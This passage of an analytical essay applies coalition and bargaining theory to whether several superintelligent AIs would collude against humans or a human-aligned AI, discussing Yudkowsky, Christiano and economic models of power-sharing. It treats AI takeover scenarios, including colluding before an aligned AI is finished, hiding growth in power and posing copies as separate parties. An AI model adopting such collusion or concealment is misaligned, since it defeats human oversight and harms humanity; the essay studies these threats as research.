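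Yudkowsky also accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other. He asked what anyone could do with them that would stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering, planning and adversarial testing, to build up physical defences before stronger AIs existed. These defences would limit what the stronger AIs could do, whatever they planned. In terms of the three-party game, this would reduce what M1 and M2 can take, whether or not they act together.

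### Early AIs and later ones

Paul Christiano objects mainly to the timing. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written about a week after *AGI Ruin* appeared, he says that reasoning about each other's code will probably not matter much when AIs first cooperate. He expects those systems to be messy, so they will have to understand one another by watching behaviour and using much the same tools and strategies as humans do. If so, M1 would at first have little advantage over a human expert in judging whether to trust M2.

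Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that AIs would want to cooperate against humans with the claim that no activity humans can verify and train for would work as a check on them. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs both claims. Developers can reward a system for finding strong objections to another system's proposals, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to score better, will then favour systems that compete well. This approach depends on what training selects for, rather than on whether the AIs would be better off cooperating. Christiano adds that he may be misreading point 35, which might be aimed at weaker proposals.

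That point, number 35 in Yudkowsky's list, was among the most controversial when eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on every item, according to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). One respondent agreed with it and found it hard to imagine sufficiently intelligent AIs playing any game that people intended. Another would reject it if Yudkowsky meant it to cover debate, a method in which AIs argue against each other to help people judge an answer.

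The phrase "sufficiently intelligent" does not specify when the claim starts to apply. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* criticizes much of the list for the same vagueness and finds that four years of progress fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. That is some evidence for a period in which AIs are very useful but cannot yet coordinate as point 35 describes. It is little evidence of what happens afterwards, and Christiano himself expects AI systems to become wildly superhuman eventually. The period may also be short. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow transition, in which world economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

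### Is the contest constant-sum?

The longest exchange under Drexler's argument began with a commenter who doubted that AIs had any more reason to ally with each other than with humans. If their goals are effectively random, the commenter said, two AIs that each want to rebuild the universe are in a strictly zero-sum contest, and any alliance between them would last only until one could overpower the other.

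In a constant-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so if there are two players, one can gain only what the other loses. Another participant, TekhneMakre, replied that two AIs are not in such a game if both might lose to humans. Suppose they were, and that P1's payoff was 1 if it got the universe, −1 if P2 got it, and 0 if neither did. A coin toss between the two AIs for the universe would be worth 0 to P1, the same as the destruction of both, so P1 would have no reason to help P2 survive.

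An AI with an unrelated goal would not have those payoffs. As the first commenter pointed out, P1 cares only whether P1 gets the universe, so it is equally badly off if P2 gets it or if nobody does. TekhneMakre then showed that this assumption makes the game something other than constant-sum:

| Outcome | P1's payoff | P2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P2 gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
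| Neither gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TekhneMakre is right about the game between two AIs. Both AIs prefer a coin toss to the third outcome. P1 would even prefer a 1% chance of winning, with a 99% chance that P2 wins, to certain destruction.

The first commenter accepted the arithmetic but said it described the wrong game. If neither AI wins, somebody else does, so humanity should be a third player, P0. Exactly one of the three ends up with everything, so the payoffs always add up to 1. The commenter argued that in this game, P0 and P1 are as likely to ally against P2 as P1 and P2 are against P0. Predicting that the AIs will unite against humans therefore requires assuming some further difference between AIs and humans.

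This too is correct, given the assumptions, but a constant sum does not stop two of three players from allying. If each has a one-in-three chance of winning alone, P1 and P2 can join forces, defeat P0 and toss a coin, which gives each a one-in-two chance. P0 and P1 could do the same to P2. This is the three-person majority game again, so the payoffs do not determine which pair will form. Yudkowsky also argues that AIs can predict each other, while humans cannot predict them. The commenter partly accepted this, because if AIs were that much better at modelling each other, humans would probably have too little power to be useful partners anyway.

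TekhneMakre gave two more reasons to reject the constant-sum assumption. Conflict uses up resources that somebody could have used, and an AI may not value the universe in proportion to how much of it it gets. The commenter dismissed the first reason because a struggle over Earth would use up a negligible part of what the winner could later reach. If that is right, Powell's d, the fraction of value that fighting destroys, is close to zero, and AIs that value resources in proportion to the amount they get have little to gain from a peaceful split.

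The commenter had no good answer to the second reason. Suppose an AI's payoff is the square root of its share. Half the universe is then worth about 0.71 to each AI, while a coin toss for all of it is worth only 0.5. Such AIs would strongly prefer to divide the universe, even if fighting wasted nothing and somebody always won. The commenter's prediction that every alliance ends in a fight therefore holds only if the AIs are insatiable, there is a large shift in power, and the parties have no way to bind themselves beforehand.

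The participants also discussed whether people could design AIs to be real opponents. Yudkowsky thought that if two AIs had exactly opposite goals, at least one of them might have a reason to betray the pact, but that building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current methods allow. The commenter thought it was easy to reverse a goal mathematically, by having one AI maximise paperclips and the other minimise them, but agreed that this did not make the strategy useful.

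### Would partly aligned AIs form their own bloc?

Like the objector to the LessWrong post, the same commenter expected rival blocs, with the partly aligned AIs on one side and the rest on the other. If AIs can examine each other's goals, those that partly share human goals can find one another. The commenter suggested that cryptographic proofs might help an AI show that its goals have some property. On this view, the ability to verify goals would help the human-aligned AIs form a bloc, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to shut humans out.

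A bloc of partly aligned AIs might also serve humans better than any one of its members would. In the commenter's example, one AI wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, while another wants to preserve them and increase it. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave their capacity for pleasure alone. The AIs agree on what their designers got right, and the designers' different mistakes tend to cancel out. This would fail if the designers made the same mistake in all of the AIs, which is plausible when developers use similar data and methods.

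Shared goals can reduce what an AI gives up by cooperating. Suppose that keeping humans safe takes 10 units of resources and that two AIs both want it. Each can contribute 5 and keep the rest for other purposes. M1 and M2, which want paperclips and thumbtacks respectively, have no common goal to split in this way. But this helps only if the AIs really share the goal, and two AIs that each obey a different government may want very different things for humans.

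The commenter's evidence was the Second World War, in which democracies allied against autocracies that had little in common with each other. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did most to win the war in Europe, and that democracies still cooperate with autocracies when it benefits them. The commenter conceded that the alliances were not pure. The Soviet case suggests instead that a party with quite different aims joins whichever side offers it better terms or threatens it less. By that reasoning, M1 might join H's bloc, so there would be no reason to expect all the misaligned AIs to be on the other side.

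The existence of an aligned bloc also doesn't determine which bloc wins. The commenter expected humans to survive with some power if the partly aligned AIs were strong enough, and thought humans were more likely doomed if the other bloc won. A sceptical reader still pictured the AIs killing everybody and dividing the universe, the only improvement being that humans might have liked a little of the result. The commenter replied that some plausible designs would not kill humans, such as an AI that aims to increase people's power to act, because killing people would remove that power. Even so, the commenter thought it unlikely that humans would stay in charge and use AIs as services.

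### A human-aligned AI among the twenty

Suppose one of the twenty superintelligences is H. Yudkowsky's reason for shutting out humans does not apply to H, because H can inspect the others and let them inspect it. His rule for cooperation depends on how likely another mind is to cooperate, not on what it wants, so an AI using that rule would include H if H were likely enough to cooperate. The restrictions that corrigibility places on H might make it a less reliable partner, but that is a drawback of a particular design.

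H would also change the position of humans. The LessWrong post concedes that any superintelligence could let humans take part in an agreement by teaching them to verify an AI's values, but assumes that none would because none cares about them. H does care, and could check the agreement's terms for them, so they would only need to judge whether to trust H. In a related remark, one DeepMind respondent doubted that point 34 was an unusually hard part of making a helper AI corrigible.

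The commenter's symmetry argument is also stronger for H than for humans. H is about as powerful as M1 and M2 and can model them, so the three may be similar players. If any two could take everything and each pair were equally likely to form, H would be left out one time in three, as often as M1 or M2.

Misaligned AIs may collude earlier, while developers are still building H. According to *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the book's supplement, they would expect an aligned superintelligence to end their chance of controlling the universe's resources and to give them only a pittance, so they would try especially hard to collude just before it was finished. This argument assumes that the aligned AI would take control of nearly everything. If M1 and M2 were already as powerful as H would become, its arrival would threaten them much less, and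 they would have less reason to unite to prevent it.

The premise about extra claimants still applies to H. Suppose each of the twenty AIs holds 5 of 100 units, and the other nineteen could seize H's 5 units but would lose 2 units doing so. They would then have 98 units, or about 5.16 each, so they would do better to include H only if it accepted less than 2 units. If H could make them lose 5 units or more, they would gain nothing by attacking, and H could keep its full share. H can therefore secure a place through the losses it can impose as well as through what it adds.

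This calculation doesn't depend on H's concern for humans. If the nineteen could gain by robbing H, then H and eighteen of the others could gain just as much by robbing M19. Yudkowsky's equilibrium of twenty cooperating AIs needs something to prevent this, such as a pact that binds all of them before any group can turn on one member. H could sign that pact just as M19 could. Without one, each AI that had just robbed H would have to consider whether the other eighteen would rob it too.

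## Power-sharing without binding agreements: the Acemoglu–Egorov–Sonin model

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, by the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006; journal version 2008), presents a theory of who ends up sharing power when nobody can make a binding promise. The theory starts from the worry that people who join together to rob someone may later rob each other. It is about dictatorships and juntas, where members of a ruling group can expel or kill a colleague and no court will stop them. The paper does not discuss machines, so any conclusion about AI systems such as M1, M2 and H is an extrapolation from human politics.

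### Who can safely join whom

Each party has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A coalition can expel everyone else if it holds more than a set fraction of the total power, which is half under simple majority. An expelled party never returns. In the simplest version, it gets nothing, and the remaining members share the resources in proportion to their power. Nobody can enforce a different division or a promise not to expel members later. Each party therefore wants to be in the final coalition, and wants that coalition to have as little total power as possible so that its own share is larger.

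A coalition that has just expelled its rivals may split again, so Acemoglu and colleagues define a self-enforcing coalition recursively, starting with the smallest. A single party is always self-enforcing. A larger coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing coalition strong enough to expel the other members. The ruling coalition is the one with the least total power among the self-enforcing coalitions that could expel everyone else. If there are none, everyone stays.

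The economists derive this rule in two ways. The first starts from four axioms, one of which requires a ruling coalition to be strong enough to win. The second uses a game in which a randomly chosen party proposes a coalition and its members vote on it in turn. After any expulsion, the survivors play again, until no further proposal succeeds. Both methods give the same ruling coalition. Unless two coalitions have exactly equal power, this coalition is unique and the parties reach it in at most one round of expulsions, because no party would help with a first round that led to its own expulsion in a second.

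Suppose H has power 3, M1 has 4 and M2 has 5. Any two hold more than half of the total of 12, so any pair could expel the third. If H and M1 expelled M2, H's share would rise from 3/12 to 3/7, but only until M1, with 4 of the remaining 7, expelled H. H therefore refuses. H and M1 would each refuse to join M2 for the same reason. Since no pair is self-enforcing and no party has more than half the power, all three stay. H gets 25% of the resources, M1 33% and M2 42%.

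If the parties could make binding agreements and choose shares freely, this would be the three-person majority game, whose core is empty. In this model, the three stay together because they cannot trust each other.

With three parties and simple majority rule, ties aside, either one party has more than half the power and rules alone, or all three stay. So M1 and M2 never expel H and then share what it had. H can be quite weak and still stay, provided that its power is greater than the difference between M1's and M2's. If M1 has 5 and M2 has 5.1, an H with power 1 is safe, because M2 cannot overpower M1 and H together. If M2 has 7, it holds 7 of 13 and expels both M1 and H.

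If M1 and M2 instead have exactly 5 each, neither can expel the other, so they form a safe pair and expel H.

### Why the strongest party often loses its place

Suppose that three misaligned AIs have powers 3, 4 and 5, and that H joins them with power 10. H is stronger than any two of them combined, so none of them will help it expel another. The three together have 12 of the total of 22, which is enough to expel H, and they are safe with each other for the reason already given. Acemoglu and colleagues use these four numbers to show that the most powerful party can lose everything.

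H would also be excluded with power 5.5, but for a different reason. It could now belong to a self-enforcing coalition, for example with the AIs that have 3 and 4, since 5.5 is less than their combined 7. But that coalition would have a total power of 12.5, so the AI with 3 would get 24% of the resources, compared with 25% in the coalition of 3, 4 and 5. The other two self-enforcing coalitions that include H have even more total power, so the original three expel H to get larger shares.

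A weaker newcomer can do better. If H arrives with power 2, the self-enforcing coalition with the least power that can win is 2, 3 and 4, which expels the AI with 5. An H with power 0.1 would be too weak to balance anyone, and the original three would expel it. But the strongest party does not always lose its place. In another of the paper's examples, with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the party with 10 is weaker than 4 and 7 together, so those three form a self-enforcing coalition and expel the party with 2.

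When the parties are almost equally strong, the number that remain depends only on how many there were at the start. Under simple majority rule, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on (2^k − 1) are self-enforcing. Among four near-equals, any three have a majority and are safe with each other, so they expel the fourth. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven stays intact because three members are too few to win, and nobody will join a coalition of four, five or six, since it would shrink in turn.

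Under these rules, if Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences were nearly equal in power and could not make binding agreements, the fifteen weakest would expel the five strongest. Each survivor's share would rise from about 5% to about 6.7%. H would keep its place unless it was one of the five strongest. This result requires every larger group to be stronger than every smaller one. For twenty parties, this holds if their powers differ from some common level by less than 5% on average. AIs from different developers might not be that similar in power.

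Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under simple majority rule, adding or removing any one party makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. They illustrate this with a group whose powers are 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. All five stay, because the party with 20 lacks a majority and the party with 10 won't help expel it, knowing that the three weakest would expel the party with 10 next. If the party with 20 dies, the three weakest do expel the party with 10. If any of the other four dies, the party with 20 has a majority and rules alone.

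The economists compare these parties to members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest ruling body. Lavrentiy Beria became the most powerful man in the country when Stalin died in March 1953, and his colleagues overthrew him within four months. The economists use their numbers to illustrate the model, not to measure anyone's power, and they say that Soviet politics was much more complicated. If a group of AIs held together for this reason, shutting down a weak misaligned AI could be dangerous, because it might have been helping to keep the strongest one in check.

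### How mergers remove the protection

H's protection in the three-party example comes from M1's fear of M2. A merger would remove that fear.

The earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, includes this case as "party formation". Before the game begins, some players can merge permanently into a single player with their combined power. The minimum winning coalition, which has the least total power among those strong enough to win, then merges and rules, whether or not its members could otherwise trust each other. The political scientist William Riker had predicted such coalitions in 1962, in a theory that let members pay each other freely.

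If H has power 3, M1 has 4 and M2 has 5, the minimum winning coalition is H and M1, which have 7 together and exclude M2. H's share rises from 25% to 43%, so mergers help H if it can take part in one. If H had 5, and the misaligned AIs had 3 and 4, those two would merge and H would lose everything.

H might be unable to merge, as Dai suspects of corrigible AIs. M1 and M2 would then be the only pair that could become safe. If H had 3 of the 12 units of power, they would hold the other 9 and could expel it. M1's share would rise from 33% to 44%, and M2's from 42% to 56%. Becoming stronger would protect H only if it had at least half of all the power, because otherwise M1 and M2 would have a majority together.

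Better commitment technology can therefore make exclusion easier. Source-code inspection, verifiable promises and jointly built successors would help M1 and M2 avoid a war with each other, and would let them act against H without fearing that one would then turn on the other. The same technology might let all three sign a pact before any two merged. But in the party-formation game a winning pair gains by merging first, so H would need the three-way pact to be available at least as early as the two-way merger.

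M1 and M2 might also make themselves safe from each other by transferring power. Suppose M2 gives half a unit to M1, so that each has 4.5. Neither can now expel the other, and together they can expel H and each take half of everything, which is more than either had before. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a related result for larger groups under simple majority. If everyone would otherwise stay, a minimum winning coalition of three or more parties can redistribute power among its members so that it rules and they all get more. A pair needs exactly equal power, which would be hard to maintain between AIs whose power keeps changing.

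The equality need not be exact if attackers require more than a simple majority. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a higher threshold as a supermajority rule. Among AIs, it could stand for a military advantage of defence over attack. With a threshold of 60%, for example, attackers need one and a half times the power of those they attack. This sounds like protection for H, but it also protects M1 from M2. With powers 3, 4 and 5, and without mergers, the rule gives these results:

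| Share of power needed to expel the rest | Pairs that can win and are safe | Who stays |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | none | H (3), M1 (4) and M2 (5) |
| More than 57.5% | H with M1, M1 with M2 | H and M1 |
| More than 60% | M1 with M2 | M1 and M2 |
| More than 65% | H with M2, M1 with M2 | H and M2 |
| More than 70% | M1 with M2 | M1 and M2 |
| More than 80% | none | H, M1 and M2 |

At 57.5%, M1 can no longer overpower H, so H and M1 can expel M2. At 60%, H and M1 are too weak to expel M2, but M1 and M2 can expel H, and M2 cannot then expel M1. At 65%, M2 can no longer overpower H, and it prefers H to M1 as a partner because its own share is then larger, so H and M2 expel M1. At 70%, H and M2 are too weak to win, so M1 and M2 expel H. At 80%, no pair can win, so all three stay. A modest advantage for defenders may therefore leave H worse off than no advantage.

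### When weakness excludes H

Whether a weak party has anything to offer a coalition depends on how the remaining power is divided, though many arguments for exclusion rest on the assumption that it has nothing. A party is pivotal when it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining. Suppose a coalition needs a majority of the power to win, M1 and M2 each have 5 units, and H has 1. Any two of the three then have a majority, and none has one alone. H is therefore pivotal exactly as often as M1 or M2, despite having a fifth of the power of either.

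Adding another strong party changes this, because no coalition then needs H's vote or force to win. With powers 5, 5, 5 and 1, any two of the strong AIs can win without H, and one strong AI with H cannot win. The same happens with powers 5, 5 and 1 if the threshold is 60%, because one strong AI and H have only 6 of 11, or about 55%.

A party that nobody needs in order to win may still help keep the winners together. The table gives the ruling coalitions when the strong AIs differ slightly, which avoids ties. The last column assumes that H can merge too.

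| Power of the misaligned AIs | Power of H | Threshold | Is H ever pivotal? | Who rules without binding agreements | Who rules if mergers are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5.1 | 1 | 50% | yes | all three | 5 and H |
| 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 1 | 50% | no | 5, 5.1 and H | 5 and 5.1 |
| 5 and 5.1 | 1 | 60% | no | 5 and 5.1 | 5 and 5.1 |

In the second row, the AIs with 5 and 5.1 units could together expel everyone else. But the stronger could then expel the weaker, so the weaker wants H to stay, since the two of them have 6 units against 5.1. Once the two AIs can merge, the weaker no longer needs H's protection, and H is expelled. In the third row, the threshold already prevents either AI from expelling the other, so H is expelled even without a merger.

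Weakness alone therefore excludes H only if H can neither help a coalition win nor prevent its members from turning on each other. Humans without any AI of comparable power could probably do neither. A human-aligned AI with a tenth of the world's resources might be able to do at least one, as long as its rivals were closely matched and could not merge.

### When the outcome of a fight is uncertain

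All these results assume that the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, assumed instead that it wins only with some probability, and found that arrangements among three parties are rarely stable.

If the attackers' total power is a and the defenders' is d, the attackers win with probability aᵏ/(aᵏ + dᵏ), where k measures how decisive an advantage in power is. When k = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power. As k grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The losers are permanently excluded. The parties care only about their expected share, and fighting destroys nothing.

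If k is greater than 1, the stronger of two remaining parties always attacks the weaker. M1 knows this, but may join M2 against H anyway. For example, if H, M1 and M2 have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and k = 2, M1 and M2 together defeat H with probability 81/90, or 90%. M1 then has a 16/41 chance of surviving M2's attack, or about 39%. Its overall chance of ending up with everything is 0.9 × 0.39, or about 35%, compared with a 33% share under peace. M2 gains more, going from a 42% share to a 55% chance of ending up with everything. H goes from a 25% share to a 10% chance of beating both of them.

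M1 refused to take part when its later defeat was certain, but now that defeat is only likely, the spoils from H are worth the risk. Stalin's career, which Polborn and Polborn also use as an example, fits this version better in one respect. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin keep Leon Trotsky from succeeding Lenin, and Stalin then turned on them. Nobody makes such a mistake in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, because everyone can foresee exactly who will win each fight.

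With k = 3, M1's chance falls to about 32.7%, and it would turn down the joint attack. Destructive fighting can put H back in danger. Suppose each fight destroys a fifth of the resources. After H's defeat, M2 would no longer gain by attacking M1, since a 66% chance of winning four fifths of what they held is worth less than the 56% it would have in peace. M1 could then expect about 34.3% from joining M2 against H, and it would accept. Polborn and Polborn point out that destructive fighting has ambiguous effects among three parties because it can deter the last two from fighting each other, which makes removing the third more attractive to them.

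Higher values of k create another danger. M1 can attack M2 without anyone's agreement, so H cannot choose peace. With k = 4, H would have a 15% chance of final victory if it stayed out, because it would probably have to face M2 next, and a 19% chance if it joined M1. H therefore joins a war it would have refused to start, and M1's chance of final victory rises to 60%.

Polborn and Polborn find stable arrangements only when all three parties differ substantially in power and k is neither too low nor too high. When the three are nearly equal, some pair always gains by attacking the third. This nearly reverses the earlier result, in which three near-equals were safe. H's protection depends on how predictable war between AIs would be, which nobody knows.

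### An experiment on partners who are too strong

In a laboratory experiment, people avoided partners who could later take everything. Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, had 240 participants play in groups of four for a prize of 48 units. Three weak players had 4 votes each, and one strong player had either 7 or 9. Any coalition with a majority of the votes could claim the prize, so the strong player needed only one weak partner, while the weak players could win if all three united.

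In some sessions, players agreed on a coalition and a division of the prize at the same time, and both were binding. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, which required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 votes had 64% of the votes in a two-player coalition, so it needed its partner's consent. With 9 votes, it had 69% and could keep the whole prize.

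The extra two votes made no significant difference to how often the strong player was in the winning coalition when agreements were binding. When the division came later, the extra votes made the strong player significantly less likely to be included and lowered its average payoff. A player with 9 votes still had this problem when players could state their intentions beforehand.

The experiment supports the idea that weak parties look ahead, but it is not a full test of Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, because players did not have to share the prize in proportion to their votes. The two-thirds rule also limited the strong player's power. Under a simple majority, the strong player would have dominated a weak partner whether it had 7 votes or 9. Ke and colleagues also found that binding agreements helped the player whom others would otherwise have avoided. If the same holds for AIs, the strongest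 misaligned AI would gain a great deal from making itself verifiable, since weaker AIs would otherwise have good reason to unite against it.

### Where AIs would differ from juntas

Unlike a member of a junta, an AI can run as many copies of itself as its hardware allows. If the copies share one goal, a million copies of M2 count as one party with M2's total power. The results about groups of 3, 7 and 15 then apply to the number of distinct goals, not the number of running systems. Copying also makes expulsion less final than executing a general, because an AI that has lost its data centres might survive on hidden hardware and rejoin the contest. Acemoglu and colleagues say that one of the two most important tasks for future research is to allow expelled parties some later influence in the model.

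The other task is to extend the theory to repeated games with shocks, which would matter even more for AIs. Power in the existing model never changes. Suppose H, M1 and M2 have power 3, 4 and 5, but M2's power will soon double to 10 while the others' stays the same. M2 will then have 10 of 17 and can expel both. M1 would therefore like to attack now, while it and H have a combined power of 7 against M2's 5. H knows that M1 would probably turn on it afterwards, but if H refuses to join, M2 will expel it anyway. Fear of M1 therefore no longer deters H, and even a small chance that M1 would spare it would be enough to make it join the attack.

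The parties also have to know how strong each of them is. A difference too small for any outsider to measure, such as that between a power of 5.1 and 5.2, can determine which AI loses its place. Some sources of power, such as an undisclosed method of attack, also work only while they are secret. In Polborn and Polborn's model, the outcome of each fight is random, but everyone still knows everyone's power.

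Fearon argued that in ordinary bargaining each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Without binding agreements, a party may instead have a reason to understate it. In one example by Acemoglu and colleagues, five parties have powers 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and the party with 21 rules together with those that have 2 and 20. If the strongest party's power rises to 40, the parties with 10, 15 and 20 expel it. An AI in that position would do better to hide its growth or give up some of its power. Hiding may be harder for H than for M1 and M2 if the humans H serves insist on publishing what it can do.

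## Compromise between different values: Treutlein's results on the core

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, every party wants the same thing, a larger share, so power alone determines who stays. But a merger is meant to serve its members' goals, and some goals are easier to serve together than others. M1 and M2 might leave H out because human values are hard to combine with theirs, even if H is powerful and keeps its promises.

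Treutlein built his model of compromise for agents in separate parts of the universe, who can never interact but may treat their own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents will cooperate. Its results on coalitions apply more widely because they depend only on what each party can do for the others and whether the parties can commit to a compromise. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that humans or early AIs should act on the idea of cooperating with such distant agents, but that objection doesn't affect the coalition results.

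### A bargain that two of the three would leave

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight a joint agent should give each member. One answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is its payoff minus its payoff at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. For payoffs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and disagreement payoffs d₁, d₂ and d₃, the product is (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)(x₃ − d₃). Multiplying all of M1's utilities by ten multiplies every such product by ten, so the solution selects the same outcome, and the parties' utilities don't need a common unit.

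Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to rules that convert everyone's utilities to a common scale and add them, because those rules can leave a party worse off than it would be without a compromise. In one of his examples, two parties get 0 each if they ignore each other, but under a rule that equalises the variance of their utilities, one gets −1 and the other gets 3. The Nash solution never leaves anyone below the disagreement point. However, it favours goals that several parties share, since each party's gains enter the product separately. If two parties with the same goal divide a surplus with a third party, two thirds of it goes towards their goal. An AI that could pass off two copies of itself as separate parties would therefore double its weight.

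Nash's rule assumes that if one party refuses, everybody falls back to the disagreement point. But two of the three could still compromise with each other without the third. Treutlein gives an example with three parties, called M1, M2 and H here. Each cell in the table lists what a choice gives to M1, M2 and H, in that order. A party's payoff is the sum of what all three parties' choices give it.

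| | Serve only itself | Serve M1 and M2 | Serve all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1's options | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| M2's options | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| H's options | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | none |

If each party serves only itself, each gets 3, which is the disagreement point. The Nash solution gives 4.33 each to M1 and M2 and 5.67 to H. M1 and M2 serve all three parties two thirds of the time and only their own pair the rest of the time, while H gains the most and still serves only itself. M1 and M2 can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they block the agreement.

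A stable outcome does exist, with 5 each for M1 and M2 and 3 for H, which is what H would have had anyway. H cannot get more by trading. When M1 switches from serving the pair to serving all three, M1 and M2 each lose 0.5 and H gains 2, but to make up their loss, H would have to stop serving itself and lose 3. M1 and M2 could help H at little loss to themselves, and they leave it out because it cannot help them on similar terms, not because they are hostile to it.

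To prevent this, Treutlein suggests a different disagreement point, in which each party gets the best it could achieve alone if the others made the compromise among themselves that was worst for it. In this example, that is still 3 for everyone, so the Nash solution does not change and M1 and M2 still leave. He also suggests using an outcome already in the core as the disagreement point. This works because any agreement that improves on such an outcome for everyone is at least as hard to block.

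### When a stable compromise exists

Treutlein proves that the core is never empty under two assumptions. The first is additive separability, which means that each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each party's actions, as in the table. The second is that a coalition expects the parties it leaves out to form whichever coalitions, and choose whichever efficient compromise, would be worst for it, but not to hurt it merely as punishment. This expectation makes leaving less attractive.

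The proof relies on a theorem that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1967. Suppose that each of the three possible pairs could guarantee its members certain payoffs, with each party getting the same amount in either of its pairs. Scarf's theorem requires that all three together could then provide those payoffs too, and that the same holds for other overlapping sets of coalitions. With additive utilities, they can, if each party spends half its effort on what it would do in one of its pairs and half on what it would do in the other. M2 then spends half its effort treating M1 as a partner and the other half acting as it would in a pair with H, which is at least as good for M1 as the worst case M1 had allowed for. The same is true of H's effort, so M1 gets at least the payoff it was promised.

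The three-person majority game has an empty core, so it must violate one of the assumptions of Treutlein's theorem. It violates the first, because any two parties can take what the third has. How H's resources affect M1 then depends on whether M1 and M2 act together, not just on H's choice. The theorem therefore covers AIs that have secure control of their own resources, but not AIs that can seize each other's.

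If a coalition instead expects outsiders to respond with a Nash equilibrium, the core can be empty even when utilities are additive. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice, so here each outsider serves only itself. The core is empty in Treutlein's earlier example, where three players get 5, 5 and 15 separately, and the first two can get 8 each from a shared goal that leaves the third with 5. All three would gain by agreeing on 6, 6 and 17, but the first two would refuse because they can get 8 each. If the third player stops expecting to get 15, the division of 8, 8 and 5 becomes stable.

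A stable compromise can therefore be very bad for H, because the other parties' joint project may be incompatible with what H values. For example, M1 and M2 might each leave a different part of the Earth's surface alone while working separately, but then agree on a single design that uses all of it.

### What H adds when returns diminish

H is a more attractive partner if the other AIs' goals have diminishing returns. Suppose each party controls one region with one unit of resources, and its payoff from each region is the square root of the resources used there for its goal. Alone, a party gets √1 = 1. If two parties split both regions equally, each gets 2 × √½, or about 1.41. If three parties split three regions equally, each gets 3 × √⅓, or about 1.73. M1 and M2 therefore both gain when H joins, even though each gives up more of its own region.

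| How a party values resources | Alone | Two parties share | Three parties share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, separately in each region | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Logarithm, separately in each region | 1 | 1.93 | 2.84 |
| Square root of the total across regions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithmic row shows payoffs relative to being alone, for regions with a billion units each. Treutlein uses logarithmic returns to reproduce Eric Drexler's idea that when resources are vast, reaching any agreement matters far more to each party than enlarging its share.

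With square-root returns, even a very small H could do well. Suppose H's region has only 0.01 units, about half a percent of all resources. If the three divide every region in the same proportions, M1 and M2 could give H as much as 9% of all resources and still each get at least the 1.41 they would get as a pair. H's payoff would rise from 0.1 to about 0.64. This is possible because the first few resources a party gets in a region are worth the most to it, so M1 and M2 gain enough from H's tiny region to make up for what they give H in their own.

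All this requires returns to diminish separately in each region. An AI that counts paperclips wherever they are has no reason to value its first paperclip in H's region more than another one at home. If its returns diminish with the total, equal sharing leaves it with one unit of resources, as before, and a payoff of 1. Treutlein's assumption of additive separability rules out goals with returns that diminish with the total, as well as goals that depend on an average, such as the average happiness of all beings. Separate returns are a natural assumption for his distant universes, but a less natural one for AIs in one solar system. The assumption might hold for an AI that wanted a working outpost or a preserved sample in every region.

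The gain also shrinks quickly if the parties are bad at serving each other's goals. With two parties and square-root returns, the best division raises each party's payoff by 41% if both regions are equally useful to it, but by only about 5% if the other party's region is a third as useful to it as its own. With logarithmic returns and a billion units per region, the gain falls less steeply, from 93% to about 30%. In Treutlein's own version, the parties are unsure whether a partner exists, but he points out that a partner who is unlikely to exist has the same effect as one who can't help much.

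With linear returns, a party that gets a third of three equal regions has what it started with, so H's only contribution is helping to avoid conflict. The main exception is when some regions suit some goals better, as with the sites that yield different numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks. *Convergence and Compromise*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists other differences that could still support trade between very advanced parties. Some may prefer nearby resources, want resources sooner, or mind risk more than others do.

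### Unrelated, shared and opposed goals

Parties with unrelated linear goals could also gain from what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which uses the same resources to serve both goals almost fully. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society that is both blissful and wise. M1 and M2 would need an object that was nearly a perfect paperclip and nearly a perfect thumbtack. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even then, two parties with equal resources could at most double their payoffs. A hundredfold gain would require one good that was almost ideal for a hundred different value systems.

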